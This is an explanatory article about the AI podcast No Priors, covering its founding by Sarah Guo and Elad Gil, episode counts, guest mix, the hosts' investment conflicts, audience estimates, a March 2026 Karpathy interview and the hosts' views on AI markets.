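# No Priors: the AI podcast of Sarah Guo and Elad Gil

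## What is No Priors, and how did it begin?

*No Priors* is an English-language interview podcast about artificial intelligence (AI), hosted by Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, who both invest in young technology companies. Most weeks, one or both of them interview someone who builds, studies or sells AI systems for about forty minutes. The show began in February 2023, roughly two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was still running in November 2026, with at least 186 episodes released.

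Conviction, Guo's venture capital firm, owns the podcast. It specialises in AI, investing clients' money in young private companies in return for part ownership. The podcast's owner therefore has money in the industry the show covers, and in some of the guests' own businesses. The clearest evidence of ownership is the podcast's feed, the file that listening apps read to find each episode's details. The feed, Conviction's *No Priors* (2023), lists the firm as owner, copyright holder and author of every episode, and Gil only as co-host.

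### The two hosts

Guo came to the show from Greylock Partners, a long-established venture capital firm. According to AI Engineer's *Sarah Guo*, a speaker page from a conference for software engineers, she joined Greylock in 2013 after working at Goldman Sachs and became a general partner in 2018. General partners are the senior people who choose a firm's investments and answer to its clients for them. Guo's website says she was a general partner for about ten years, but Colossus' *The Power of Conviction*, an interview with her on another investing podcast, puts her whole time at Greylock at nine. The conference's dates fit the second figure, with a little over four of those years as general partner.

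Guo founded Conviction in 2022 with a first fund of about $100 million. The firm stayed small, and in *She was one of the youngest general partners in venture capital* (2025), a profile for the business magazine *Fortune*, Garfinkle counted eight people on staff, including Guo and Mike Vernal, a former partner at the much larger firm Sequoia. Guo was still looking for office space when ChatGPT came out, so the firm and the podcast took shape in the same few months.

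Gil started companies before he became known as an investor. He co-founded Mixer Labs, which Twitter bought, and the genetic testing company Color Health, called Color Genomics in Y Combinator's *Elad Gil Shares Advice from the High Growth Handbook*. The handbook is his guide to running a start-up once it begins to grow quickly. Farnam Street's *Elad Gil* lists the home-rental site Airbnb, the payments company Stripe, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the weapons maker Anduril among his investments. According to the show's own description, he has stakes in more than 40 companies now worth at least $1 billion each. Garfinkle calls him a "solo GP", an investor who runs a fund without partners.

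### February 2023

The trailer and the first full episode are dated to the same hour on 2 February 2023. Four more episodes followed within three weeks.

| Date (2023) | Guest | Organisation | Host or hosts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Noam Brown | Meta | Guo and Gil | 59 min |
| 9 February | Cristobal Valenzuela | Runway | Guo and Gil | 47 min |
| 16 February | Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Guo and Gil | 46 min |
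| 20 February | Keller Rinaudo Cliffton | Zipline | Guo | 46 min |
| 23 February | Clem Delangue | Hugging Face | Guo and Gil | 32 min |

Brown was a research scientist who had helped create Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Players win by negotiating and breaking alliances, so Cicero had to bargain with people in ordinary language. Guo and Gil asked him why research should be risky, how soon AI systems would negotiate with humans in real life, and whether making models larger was the only way forward. The next four guests ran Runway, which makes video tools; Stability AI, which was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion; Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone; and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. The mix of one researcher and several founders matches the plan in the trailer, which was for conversations about the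 technical state of the art and its effect on business, with the hosts pressing guests to predict what comes next.

The written description of the two-minute trailer raises the question of whether people in ten years will have to please "our AGI overlords" or will have unlocked unlimited human potential. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. The show's standing description has four calmer questions: how far away AGI is, which markets AI might disrupt, how commerce, culture and society will change, and what is happening in research. In late August 2026, those questions still appeared word for word on No Priors' channel page at Megaphone, the company that stores and delivers the audio.

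The early episode notes used the term AGI loosely. The description of Brown's interview opens by crediting AGI with beating top players at chess, poker and Diplomacy, but each of those victories came from a program built for a particular kind of game, which is nearly the opposite of general intelligence.

### The name

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. For example, a doctor might assume before any test that a patient has a one percent chance of having a certain disease, then raise that estimate after a positive result. The method requires a starting probability to revise, so it doesn't strictly allow "no priors". The title makes more sense as a loose instruction to distrust what one already believes.

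Garfinkle connects this to Guo's view of investing. Guo told her that many existing beliefs about markets "just don't make sense anymore", because the technology changes so much. In 2016, for example, Guo considered leaving Greylock to build an AI language-learning business with Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, but decided that the technology was not ready. By 2025 she thought such a market had become possible, so an investor who still dismissed the idea because it was unworkable in 2016 would have been relying on an outdated prior. She told Luis von Ahn, co-founder of the language app Duolingo, that he had got it right, and both he and Ng came on the podcast later in 2025.

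The connection between that view and the title is Garfinkle's own, and she hedges it with "in some sense". Her profile is good evidence of what Guo meant by "priors" in 2025, but weaker evidence of why Guo and Gil chose the name in early 2023. The name of Guo's firm, Conviction, suggests a contrasting attitude to belief. On her website, Guo describes conviction as a temporary suspension of doubt that lets a person act and hold a belief steady long enough to test it, sometimes for years.

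### How an episode is made

A typical episode is one conversation about one company or research team. The interview of 18 June 2026 with Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, follows this format. It starts with a one-minute teaser and an introduction of about twenty seconds. Guo and Gil then ask why he took the job, and move on to Intel's culture, its supply chain, the physical limits of chip design, government funding, and what investors misunderstand about the company. The conversation ends just before the 45-minute mark. The episode's description lists chapters with timestamps so that listeners can jump to a topic.

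Episode notes contained more in 2023. Brown's linked to a documentary, a newspaper story and three articles in the journal *Science* about his game-playing programs. The entries from June 2026 and that autumn have no reading lists but still include the summary, the chapters and the social media names of hosts and guests. No Priors' link page also links to a YouTube channel, a TikTok account, transcripts and an email list.

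Guo and Gil often host together, but not always. Between 18 September and 19 November 2026, the show released eleven episodes with one guest each, the last of them No Priors' *Superintelligence Needs the Physical World* (2026). Guo and Gil hosted five together, Guo hosted five alone, and Gil hosted one alone. A remark in a given episode may therefore reflect only one host's thinking.

The site Hopper lists 100 episodes of No Priors from 27 June 2024 to 9 July 2026. Of these, 91 run between 25 and 60 minutes, and half last less than 40. The longest, from January 2026, is a 76-minute interview with Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer NVIDIA. The show is very nearly weekly, with the 100 episodes released over 106 weeks, usually on a Thursday. The longest gap was 20 days, across Christmas and New Year 2025–26. Occasionally two episodes come out within a day of each other, as on 22 and 23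 October 2026, when the head of CrowdStrike and the head of technology at Cloudflare both talked about computer security.

In some episodes, Guo and Gil talk to each other without a guest, usually about recent news or the year ahead. Apart from compilations, six titles in the Hopper list name only the two of them as speakers. Five of these episodes are under half an hour, and the sixth, a forecast for 2026 released in December 2025, is 40 minutes. These host-only episodes matter more than their number suggests, because the hosts have to give their own answers, while in interviews they mostly ask questions.

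The same list includes three "best of" compilations, from July 2024, December 2024 and October 2025. The last, at 18 minutes, is the shortest of the hundred items. In an early series called Founder Stories, entrepreneurs told how their companies came about, and the Zipline interview was a bonus episode in that series. Two episodes in January 2025 were largely about wildfires rather than AI, the first with an investor who specialises in them and the second with the Los Angeles property developer Rick Caruso.

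Live recordings are a more recent development. In January 2026 the podcast released an episode with CJ Desai, chief executive of the database company MongoDB, under the label "No Priors Live". That October Guo interviewed Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, at the company's conference, Cloudflare Connect. At Build, Microsoft's conference for developers, Guo and Gil joined swyx, the host of *Latent Space*, a podcast for AI engineers, to interview Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 42 minutes. The episode came out on 4 June 2026 and covered subjects ranging from Microsoft's strategy for training models to the effect of data centres on nearby towns. At both conferences the guest's company ran the event, which made the setting friendlier than a studio chosen by the hosts.

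The Nadella episode also shows that titles don't reliably identify a recording, so a date and a guest's name are safer. In the feed, its title is about every company finding a place in the AI ecosystem. Hopper lists the same conversation, with the same date and length, under a title about the "full-stack builder".

### How many episodes there are

Published episode totals for the show differ, mostly because people counted on different days and some included the trailer. The feed numbers every full episode, including bonus episodes, but not the trailer. The Intel interview of 18 June 2026 was number 166. In late August, Megaphone's channel page showed 176 items, or 175 without the trailer. That is nine more than in June, about what a weekly show would release in that time.

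Smaller discrepancies have the same cause. In mid-May 2026 the directory Play Podcasts listed 162 episodes of Conviction's *No Priors*. Based on the feed's numbering, the newest episode at that point would have been number 161, so the directory had probably counted the trailer. Another directory, Podfriend, listed 164 episodes of the same podcast in early June, which matches the feed's number for the Nadella episode.

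No Priors had released at least 187 items by 19 November 2026, or 186 without the trailer. This total adds eleven autumn releases to the 176 counted in August. The true figure is likely a little higher, since the total leaves out anything released between late August and 18 September. There are fewer separate interviews, because the total includes compilations and host-only episodes.

### Production and money

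Conviction, a firm of eight people, appears to have outside help with the weekly programme. The owner's contact address in the podcast's feed belongs to Pod People, a podcast production company. Audio files from both February 2023 and June 2026 have names beginning with "PDP", which is consistent with Pod People handling them throughout. Neither detail shows how the work is divided, or who decides on guests and edits.

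It is unclear whether the show carries advertising. The Podnews page for Conviction's *No Priors* (2023) includes a notice that the podcast "may use" listener tracking and inserted content, which can mean advertisements chosen by a listener's location. The notice describes services Megaphone offers its customers, and Podnews adds that a particular podcast may not use them. The eleven episode descriptions from autumn 2026 name no sponsor, and their chapter lists show no advertising break. This is evidence against the usual kind of sponsorship, where a host reads a message and the notes carry a link. However, Megaphone's software could still add advertisements at download, which would leave no trace in the notes.

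Conviction most likely pays for the podcast itself. A venture capital firm has reasons to do so even if the show earns nothing directly, because founders choose investors partly by reputation, and a weekly interview lets Guo talk with people whose companies she might want to back.

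## Who appears on the show, and who listens?

Guests on *No Priors* come mostly from business. The largest group comes from application companies, which build products for particular users, such as lawyers or doctors, often using other firms' AI models. Of the show's 100 episodes on Hopper's list, which covers June 2024 to July 2026, 89 are interviews, three are compilations and eight have no guest.

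| Class | Which guests count | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Application companies | People from private companies that sell software to particular users, such as Harvey (law) and Abridge (medicine) | 18 |
| Large established firms | People from companies listed on a stock exchange, or from their subsidiaries, such as SAP and GitHub | 13 |
| Chips and infrastructure | People whose companies make chips or chip cooling, or sell computing power, training data or testing tools to AI developers | 11 |
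| Frontier labs | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models | 7 |
| Other model developers | People from start-ups that mainly train their own models, such as Cohere and World Labs | 7 |
| Biology | People from biotechnology companies, research institutes and their suppliers | 6 |
| Robotics and vehicles | People who make robots, cars or self-driving systems | 6 |
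| Government | US officials | 5 |
| Energy, minerals and materials | People from companies that produce, store or search for them | 4 |
| AI safety organisations | People from bodies that work mainly on the risks of AI | 1 |
| Others | Investors, analysts, independent researchers and people from businesses outside AI | 11 |

Each interview counts once, under the guest's job at the time. A company's field takes priority over its size, so Intel and NVIDIA count under chips and the carmaker Rivian under vehicles. A few placements are debatable. ElevenLabs trains its own voice models but also sells finished products, and Amazon's cloud business could count under infrastructure instead of large firms. The government total includes both interviews with Jacob Helberg, although only the title of the second, from May 2026, gives his State Department post. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI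 Safety, is the only guest from a safety organisation.

Three of the seven lab interviews were with OpenAI staff, three with Google DeepMind staff and one with Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most were with people who had worked on a particular system, such as OpenAI's research tool Deep Research or DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, and none was with a lab's chief executive. An outside review of the podcast, last checked in May 2026, praises its "rare access to AI lab leadership", which is generous for this period.

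### How the guest list has changed

Within these two years, the mix of guests shifted from application companies towards large established firms. From late June to December 2024, application companies supplied 7 of 21 interviews and large firms only one. From January to early July 2026, application companies supplied 2 of 24 and large firms 7, including Microsoft, SAP, ServiceNow and Booking.com. The show may have become important enough for the heads of listed companies to want to appear on it, or the hosts may have wanted to know how big companies were using AI, now that many of them were. The titles fit both explanations.

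None of the first five guests, who appeared in February 2023, worked in government or ran the kind of application company that later became the show's staple. An older catalogue of Conviction's episodes also includes Frank Slootman, then head of the data company Snowflake, and Devi Parikh, a Meta researcher like the show's first guest, Noam Brown. Slootman's successor at Snowflake, Sridhar Ramaswamy, appeared in November 2025, and Brown returned in June 2026 as a researcher at OpenAI.

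Four of the five government interviews date from July 2025 or later. The other is the October 2024 episode with Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency.

### Guests whose companies the hosts own part of

At least 12 of the 89 interviews, about one in seven, were with people from companies in which Conviction or Gil holds or has held a stake. Including less certain sources raises the total to 23, about a quarter.

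The best evidence is Gil's own website, which names seven companies that supplied guests. For Conviction, AI Engineer's biography of Guo names four. One of them, Harvey, is also on Gil's list, and Garfinkle independently reports three of the four. Two outside directories add more names, Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Conviction Capital* and Fundable's profile of Gil's firm, *Gil & Co*.

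| Evidence | Companies it adds | Interviews added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gil | Airtable, Applied Intuition, Braintrust, Brex, Harvey (twice), Notion, Rippling (twice) | 9 | 9 |
| AI Engineer | Baseten, OpenEvidence, Sierra | 3 | 12 |
| Startups Gallery | Cartesia, Foundry | 2 | 14 |
| Fundable, excluding labs | Abridge, Cerebras, Decagon (twice), Waymo | 5 | 19 |
| Fundable, labs | OpenAI (three times), Anthropic | 4 | 23 |

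The first two rows are the safest. The lab interviews need separate treatment because a small stake in OpenAI gives a host less reason to invite one of its researchers than a large stake in a young company gives to invite its founder. The lab interviews also involve only one host's investments, since Guo has never owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The AI Corner's newsletter profile *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars*.

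StackBlitz, whose chief executive discussed its website builder Bolt in December 2024, is not in the total, because neither Gil's website nor Guo's biography lists it.

The overlap is much heavier among application companies than elsewhere. Nine of the 18 interviews with such companies involve ones named by Gil or in Guo's biography, and adding Abridge and Decagon brings the number to 12. This is roughly what one would expect, since the hosts make their living by backing such companies. But when a founder on the show explains why an AI product for lawyers or office workers will succeed, the chance that a host has invested in the founder's company is about half or higher.

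The lists mostly omit investment dates, so the overlap often doesn't show whether Conviction invested before or after the interview. PipeSeed's *Conviction Partners*, a database of funding rounds, links Conviction to a $210 million round for OpenEvidence in July 2025, seven weeks before the company's founder came on the show. The order may have been reversed for Vevo Therapeutics, which appeared in February 2025 and later changed its name to Tahoe Therapeutics. It raised $30 million that August in a round that PipeSeed also links to Conviction. If that was Conviction's first investment in the company, the interview came before any stake, so Vevo is not among the 23.

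Gil invested in Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI products, and says on his website that he also helped start it. The company's chief executive appeared on the show in October 2024.

### Disclosure, promotion and access

The standing description in Conviction's feed identifies both hosts as investors but doesn't name any guest's company as a holding. Readers can tell that a conflict of interest is possible, but not that Gil invested in Rippling or that Conviction backed Sierra. The hosts can also mention a stake during an episode, and a sentence at the start of an interview would help most listeners more than a line in the notes. There is no published count of how often Guo and Gil disclose stakes aloud.

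The objection to these interviews is that they promote companies the hosts have invested in. A young company needs customers, employees and further investors, and a friendly forty-minute conversation can help it find all three. If the company becomes more valuable, so does the host's stake. The hosts could promote a company just by choosing the guest and leaving out an awkward question, without anyone saying anything false.

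The guest list gives some evidence against the crudest version of this objection, that the hosts keep their companies' competitors off the show. Brex, which is on Gil's list, came on the show on 8 August 2024 to discuss software for managing company spending. A week later the guests were from Ramp, its direct competitor, which is not on his list. In customer service, Conviction backs Sierra and Gil reportedly backs Decagon. Both sell AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, and both have been on the show.

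Defenders of the format can also argue that founders have reasons to talk to investors, and that an investor who has seen many similar businesses can spot a weak answer about costs or competition. The reviewer who praised the show's access says its questions focus more on business models than engineering, which makes it more useful to founders than to people who want technical detail. A British listener whose September 2023 review appears on Chartable, a podcast statistics site, found the questions informative and sometimes challenging.

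This reply is persuasive about the quality of the questions but does not remove the conflict of interest. Owning part of a company helps a host know it well enough to ask about its worst problem, but also gives the host a financial reason not to. Listeners can allow for that only if they know about the stake, so there is a strong case for naming it in each interview, even if every question is good.

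### How large is the audience?

There appears to be no audited public figure for the podcast's audience. Conviction should have much better numbers for its show than outsiders do. According to the show's Podnews page, Megaphone calculates download statistics for its customers from details such as a device's internet address. Outsiders have to rely on subscriber counts, ratings and chart positions, each of which measures something different.

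In late May 2026, Conviction's YouTube channel had 82,200 subscribers and 2,878,985 total views across 337 videos, according to an online counter. The average of about 8,500 views per video is a poor guide to a typical interview because the channel had roughly twice as many videos as the podcast had episodes, and the extra ones are probably short clips. Someone who returns to a long interview may also be counted more than once. The total excludes people who listen in an audio app.

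Around mid-March 2026, the podcast directory Rephonic listed No Priors at 4.4 out of 5 from 352 ratings. It also listed the show as 54th among technology podcasts on Apple's US chart, 62nd in Australia, 69th in the United Kingdom and 87th in Germany. These ranks show that the podcast was doing well relative to many others in several countries, but they can't be converted into a number of listeners. Podnews had earlier listed a score of 4.5 from 304 ratings. The difference doesn't show a decline in quality, because Podnews combined ratings from four platforms and Rephonic may have counted a different set.

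Estimates of followers are less reliable. *No Priors Podcast*, a page by the video-editing company Choppity, lists 450,000 followers on Spotify and 380,000 on Apple, while another Choppity page lists 280,000 and 350,000. Neither page includes a method, and the two Spotify figures differ by more than the show's entire YouTube following. The show is also easy to confuse with an unrelated news podcast of nearly the same name, listed on Podnews' *No Priors AI*, which had a perfect score from 46 Spotify ratings.

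These numbers don't show who the listeners are. Reviews give some hints, though people who write them are a small and unusual part of any audience. One reviewer on Chartable wrote an AI newsletter, and on Rephonic a business owner slowly coming round to AI said that a few episodes had answered pressing questions. Another reviewer, who gave one star, claimed to have fallen asleep twice while typing the review. Rephonic also lists podcasts with a similar audience, including *Dwarkesh Podcast*, *All-In* and the show of the venture capital firm a16z, which suggests, as expected, that listeners are interested in technology and investing.

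### The Karpathy episode of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 Guo interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, for 66 minutes. It was his second appearance in this period, after one in September 2024. The episode reached well beyond regular listeners, and the way it spread shows how much the podcast's audience can depend on the guest.

Karpathy mainly claimed that coding agents had changed his work almost overnight. Before December 2025 he wrote about 80 percent of his code himself and left the rest to agents, and then the proportions flipped. "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December," he told Guo, according to the automatic transcript in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He said he was in a state of "AI psychosis", meaning a restless need to find out what the agents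 could do. When one was busy he felt he should be giving work to another, and unused capacity on his subscriptions made him nervous.

Karpathy gave two examples. At home, an agent he called Dobby searched his network for smart devices and worked out how to control them. It now runs the lights, heating, music and security camera, and messages him when a delivery van arrives. The other example was AutoResearch, a project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. Karpathy sets an objective, a score to improve and limits on what the agent may change, and the agent runs one experiment after another without him. He had already tuned the model by hand and thought the job was nearly done. Overnight, the agent found improvements he had missed, including a forgotten penalty on large values in one part of the model.

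Karpathy said the method needs a result that a computer can score, so it suits making a program faster but not work where quality is hard to measure. He said that using an agent felt like talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at the same time. Models could work on a programming task for hours, but when he asked for a joke, they still told the one about atoms making everything up. Guo asked whether getting better at code was making models better at everything else, as some research groups expect. Karpathy thought this was happening a little, but not enough.

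Guo also asked Karpathy why he wasn't doing this research at a frontier lab, a question she credited to "Noam", almost certainly Noam Brown. He replied that lab employees have a large financial interest in the technology and feel pressure over what they say in public, but that outsiders lose touch with what is coming. He thought it might be best to move in and out of the labs. Anthropic reportedly hired him that May.

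His point about money also applies to investors, and this interview raised a disclosure question. Karpathy reportedly worked from Conviction's office until Anthropic hired him. Guo mentioned "walking into the office" and finding him deep in his work, but she did not explain in her introduction whose office it was or why he was there. The arrangement suggests that the show got the interview partly through a working relationship that most listeners would not have known about, though sharing an office is not the same as having a stake in his company.

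*Fortune* covered the interview the next day in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), which named *No Priors* as the source. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn covered it on the same day, in a report carried by the investment app Longport. Ma's article is mostly about the "psychosis", the end of typing code and Dobby. It leaves out AutoResearch, the limits Karpathy described and his argument about the labs, so *Fortune*'s readers got a more dramatic and less qualified account than the podcast's listeners did.

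It is harder to say how many people watched. The whole channel had about 2.9 million YouTube views two months later, which is only a loose upper limit for this one video.

Karpathy would probably have received much of the attention anyway. Three days before the episode, *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) covered AutoResearch in *Fortune*, reporting that agents had run 700 experiments in two days and that Karpathy had 1.9 million followers on X. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* had already reported his view that agents began to work in December. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) had covered his interview with a different podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in which his harshest criticism was of AI agents. The *No Priors* episode gave him an hour to explain what had changed since then, and gave reporters a memorable phrase for the change.

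## What do the hosts say about where AI is going, and were they right?

Guo and Gil expect AI models to keep improving quickly and the industry to grow much larger, but they disagree somewhat about who will profit. They give their own views mainly in talks and interviews outside the podcast and in its host-only episodes, eight of which came out between July 2024 and February 2026.

The hosts have repeatedly discussed whether a few companies will end up with most of the market. The chapter list for the September 2024 episode *Future of LLM Markets, Consolidation, and Small Models with Sarah and Elad* begins with consolidation among the makers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In February 2025 the hosts asked whether models were becoming commodities, interchangeable goods that compete on price. That May, Conviction put "AI Consolidation" in an episode title. The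 hosts explain their reasoning at length in *From SaaS to AI-First*, released on 19 February 2026. Its automatic transcript has no speaker names, but the hosts' remarks about their own staff and funds usually make clear who is talking.

### The pace of improvement

Gil's main evidence for the speed of change is the falling price of a fixed level of AI ability. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often about the size of a short word. Gil's team found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell from about $37 per million tokens to $0.25 in 21 months, or roughly 150-fold. Few people still wanted a model that old, so the team repeated the exercise with o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The price of that level of ability fell from about $26 in December 2024 to $0.30 in November 2025, or 88-fold in 11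 months. The yearly rate was about 17-fold for GPT-4's level of ability and more than 130-fold for o1's.

How far the price fell depends heavily on what counts as the same model. In *State of Startups and AI 2025*, a talk to software engineers, Guo said GPT-4's price fell from $30 to $2 in about 18 months, a fifteenfold drop. Smaller models trained to imitate it cost 10 cents, a 300-fold drop from $30.

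Guo also told the engineers not to expect a lack of new training data to stall progress, because models like o1 gave the labs another way to turn computing power into better answers. Her prediction has held up well. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

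Gil thinks changes in market leadership that used to take a decade now take a year or two, so founders have to reconsider their position far more often.

### Start-ups and established firms

The February 2026 episode came out while software companies' share prices were falling. Investors feared that customers would stop paying for subscription software, known as software as a service (SaaS), and get AI to write their own. Both hosts thought the market had overreacted.

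Gil argued that investors were generalising from tiny technical start-ups to the world's largest companies. A five-person firm can build its own customer database in a weekend, but it could have managed with a spreadsheet before. His counterexample was Samsara, which sells software and in-cab cameras to companies with vehicle fleets. He said he still held shares in the company. A fleet manager who wanted to replace Samsara would have to make and support both the cameras and the software.

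Guo's reason was that software vendors do more than write code. They also have to persuade the staff of a large bank to change how they work, satisfy its security department and maintain the system for years. She said some young AI companies in her portfolio had fewer than 50 engineers but had quickly hired close to 100 salespeople. She also worried that engineers could now generate more code than anyone reads, leaving companies with fragile programs that nobody fully understands.

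Neither host concluded that established firms were safe. Gil expected some to suffer as vendors moved from charging per employee to charging for work done, which is how Sierra and Decagon charge for their AI customer service agents. When a corporate buyer told Guo that the incumbents had enough money to recover by buying other companies, she replied that this depended on their share price. A company whose shares have collapsed can't easily use them to pay for acquisitions.

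Gil thinks new leaders are just as exposed. His example was Lotus, whose spreadsheet program grew very quickly in the 1980s before Microsoft's Excel took most of the market and Lotus sold itself to IBM. He estimated that most companies have about twelve months when they are worth more than they ever will be again. He therefore advised founders to schedule a board meeting once or twice a year to discuss selling, so that the subject would not cause alarm. He also said companies should defend themselves by selling several products together, since a single feature is easy to copy.

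Early evidence favoured the incumbents more than many investors had expected. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, had forecast that AI start-ups would displace established companies in 2025. In *Where AI is headed in 2026*, the firm reviewed its own predictions and marked this one "not yet", mainly because Google had recovered.

### Guo's case for application companies

Guo argues that frontier labs won't capture every product built on their models, because what an application company builds around a model can be substantial and valuable. Critics call an application company a "wrapper" if its product seems to be a thin layer around another company's model. They expect a lab to add the same feature and take the customers.

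Guo's argument starts from competition among the labs. If several sell models of similar quality, an application company can switch suppliers, and no lab can demand most of its profit. Guo used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, to show that Anthropic took share from OpenAI before Google recovered. She acknowledged that the data was biased, because many OpenAI customers buy directly from the company. Common standards may also make switching easier. In an April 2025 episode, the hosts discussed one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software, and saw openings for more specialised models.

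The next step concerns the work around a model. Guo's main example was Cursor, a code editor in Conviction's portfolio. It uses different models to suggest changes, merge them and index a project's files, and it collects the relevant parts of the project so the programmer doesn't have to explain them. It shows additions in green and deletions in red, in an editor many programmers already know. Guo called it "a very nice, thick, perhaps 14 or 15 billion dollar wrapper". Cursor's annual revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million in twelve months, at first without salespeople.

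She then applied the same recipe to other professions, where people who know the customers' work could build products that a general chatbot doesn't match. She gave figures for three companies in Conviction's portfolio: Sierra resolved 70 percent of customer service queries for its clients, Harvey had annual revenue of well over $70 million after two years, and a third of US doctors used OpenEvidence's medical search every week. Guo added that Sierra's chief executive, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI's board, and that OpenAI was an early investor in Harvey. She argued that neither Taylor nor OpenAI would have backed these businesses if they expected the labs to crush them.

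Guo's claim that "execution is the moat in AI" is weak. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors, but Guo described execution as available to everyone, which must include the labs. She was more cautious in February 2026, when she asked whether a company could reach $1 billion in revenue and still lose its market to Anthropic or OpenAI, and looked for protection in networks, bundled products and hardware.

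Gil takes the threat from the labs more seriously. According to TBPN Digest's *Elad Gil on AI market crystallization* (2025), he saw their move into applications as the main risk to start-ups' survival. Microsoft used its control of Windows to dominate office software, and Google used its search engine to enter travel and local listings. He expected the labs to do the same in coding, and possibly in customer support and sales.

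Coding is the hardest test of Guo's thesis. She gave four reasons why AI succeeded there first: code is structured text, a computer can check whether it works, researchers think it matters for AGI, and engineers were building tools for people like themselves. The first three reasons also make coding attractive to the labs. In law or medicine, a lab has less reason to compete and more to learn about the customer.

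The outcome for the coding companies is ambiguous. Guo cited OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a rival to Cursor, as proof that the labs didn't believe they could easily beat every competitor. The deal later fell through, and Cognition, another Conviction holding, bought Windsurf's remaining business. In 2026, Cursor joined SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, a post for a16z, Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) presented the combination as a bet on the team that improves its product fastest. By December, SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*, December 2026).

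The sale supports the claim that application companies can create great value, because a model developer bought one instead of relying on its own product. But it counts against the idea that these companies will remain independent. Investors can profit either way, so Conviction's returns could seem to confirm the thesis even if the labs end up owning the best applications.

The thesis would face a more serious problem if one lab pulled so far ahead that application companies had no real choice of supplier. This had not happened by November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranked an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second. It would also be a problem if law firms and hospitals started to buy directly from labs what they now buy from Harvey and OpenEvidence. That is harder to measure, because these companies are private and many of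 the published figures come from their investors.

Guo's position fits her portfolio closely, since Conviction backs application companies and she has reportedly never owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Conviction also holds a stake in Baseten, which runs AI models for application companies. In the No Priors episode *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch* (2026), Srivastava too argued that application companies would last, because they can use what they learn from their customers to train specialised models. An investor who believed this thesis would buy exactly these companies, so the fit doesn't show that Guo is wrong. Conviction has also hedged a little by backing two model developers, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

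Gil has invested on both sides. He has backed application companies and, reportedly, Anthropic. Mixergy's *Elad Gil backed 40 unicorns. This is next* says he has also backed OpenAI and SpaceX, and Lonsdale says in *Why AI Is Underhyped with Elad Gil* that he has backed Mistral. Neither source gives the size of his stakes or shows whether he still holds them.

### A few winners or many

The hosts disagreed most openly over how AI's profits would be distributed. Gil said a handful of companies usually account for most of the value in technology. He guessed that five companies made up about 80 percent of the value of all the start-ups backed by the Y Combinator programme, but admitted he was making the number up. Guo thought "the tail dominates", meaning the many smaller winners would matter more, because AI lets technology companies enter so many new markets.

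When Gil challenged this, Guo changed the claim. She said the largest companies would probably keep the same share of the total, but the total would be larger, so there would still be many more businesses worth $100 billion. Gil said this was possible. The revised claim is compatible with his view, but it no longer says that the tail will dominate. It's also more useful to Guo, who described her funds as small, because a small fund needs a few very large successes among young companies, whether or not those companies outweigh the giants.

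### Is AI underhyped, or a bubble?

The hosts have discussed AI hype since the show's first months, starting with No Priors' *Listener Q&A* (2023). Gil usually says that AI gets too little hype, and he told Farnam Street that it was "dramatically under-hyped".

Analysts usually measure the market by what companies spend on software, but Gil thinks they should count wages, because AI can do some of the work itself. Suppose a company pays 100 customer service workers $40,000 each a year and spends $1,000 per worker on software. A vendor that sells better software is competing for $100,000 a year, while one that sells completed work is competing for part of $4 million. TBPN Digest reports that Gil's team put the US labour that AI could assist or replace at about $5 trillion.

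That figure is an upper limit on what customers might pay, and vendors could end up with much less. If the price of AI falls as fast as Gil's calculations suggest and several companies offer the same service, competition should push their prices towards the cost of providing it. Customers would then keep most of the savings.

Gil made his other argument in the February 2026 episode by comparing how long companies took to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion in annual revenue.

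| Companies | Years from $1 billion to $10 billion |
|---|---|
| ADP, Adobe | About 20 |
| Salesforce, SAP | 8–9 |
| Microsoft | 7–8 |
| Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business | 3–5 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | About 1 |

He gave part of the credit to the internet, which lets a company reach customers worldwide at once. But he thought people who called AI a bubble were ignoring how much customers were already paying.

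Gil's comparison doesn't settle the question because it leaves out costs, and a company can grow revenue quickly by selling something for less than it costs to provide. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

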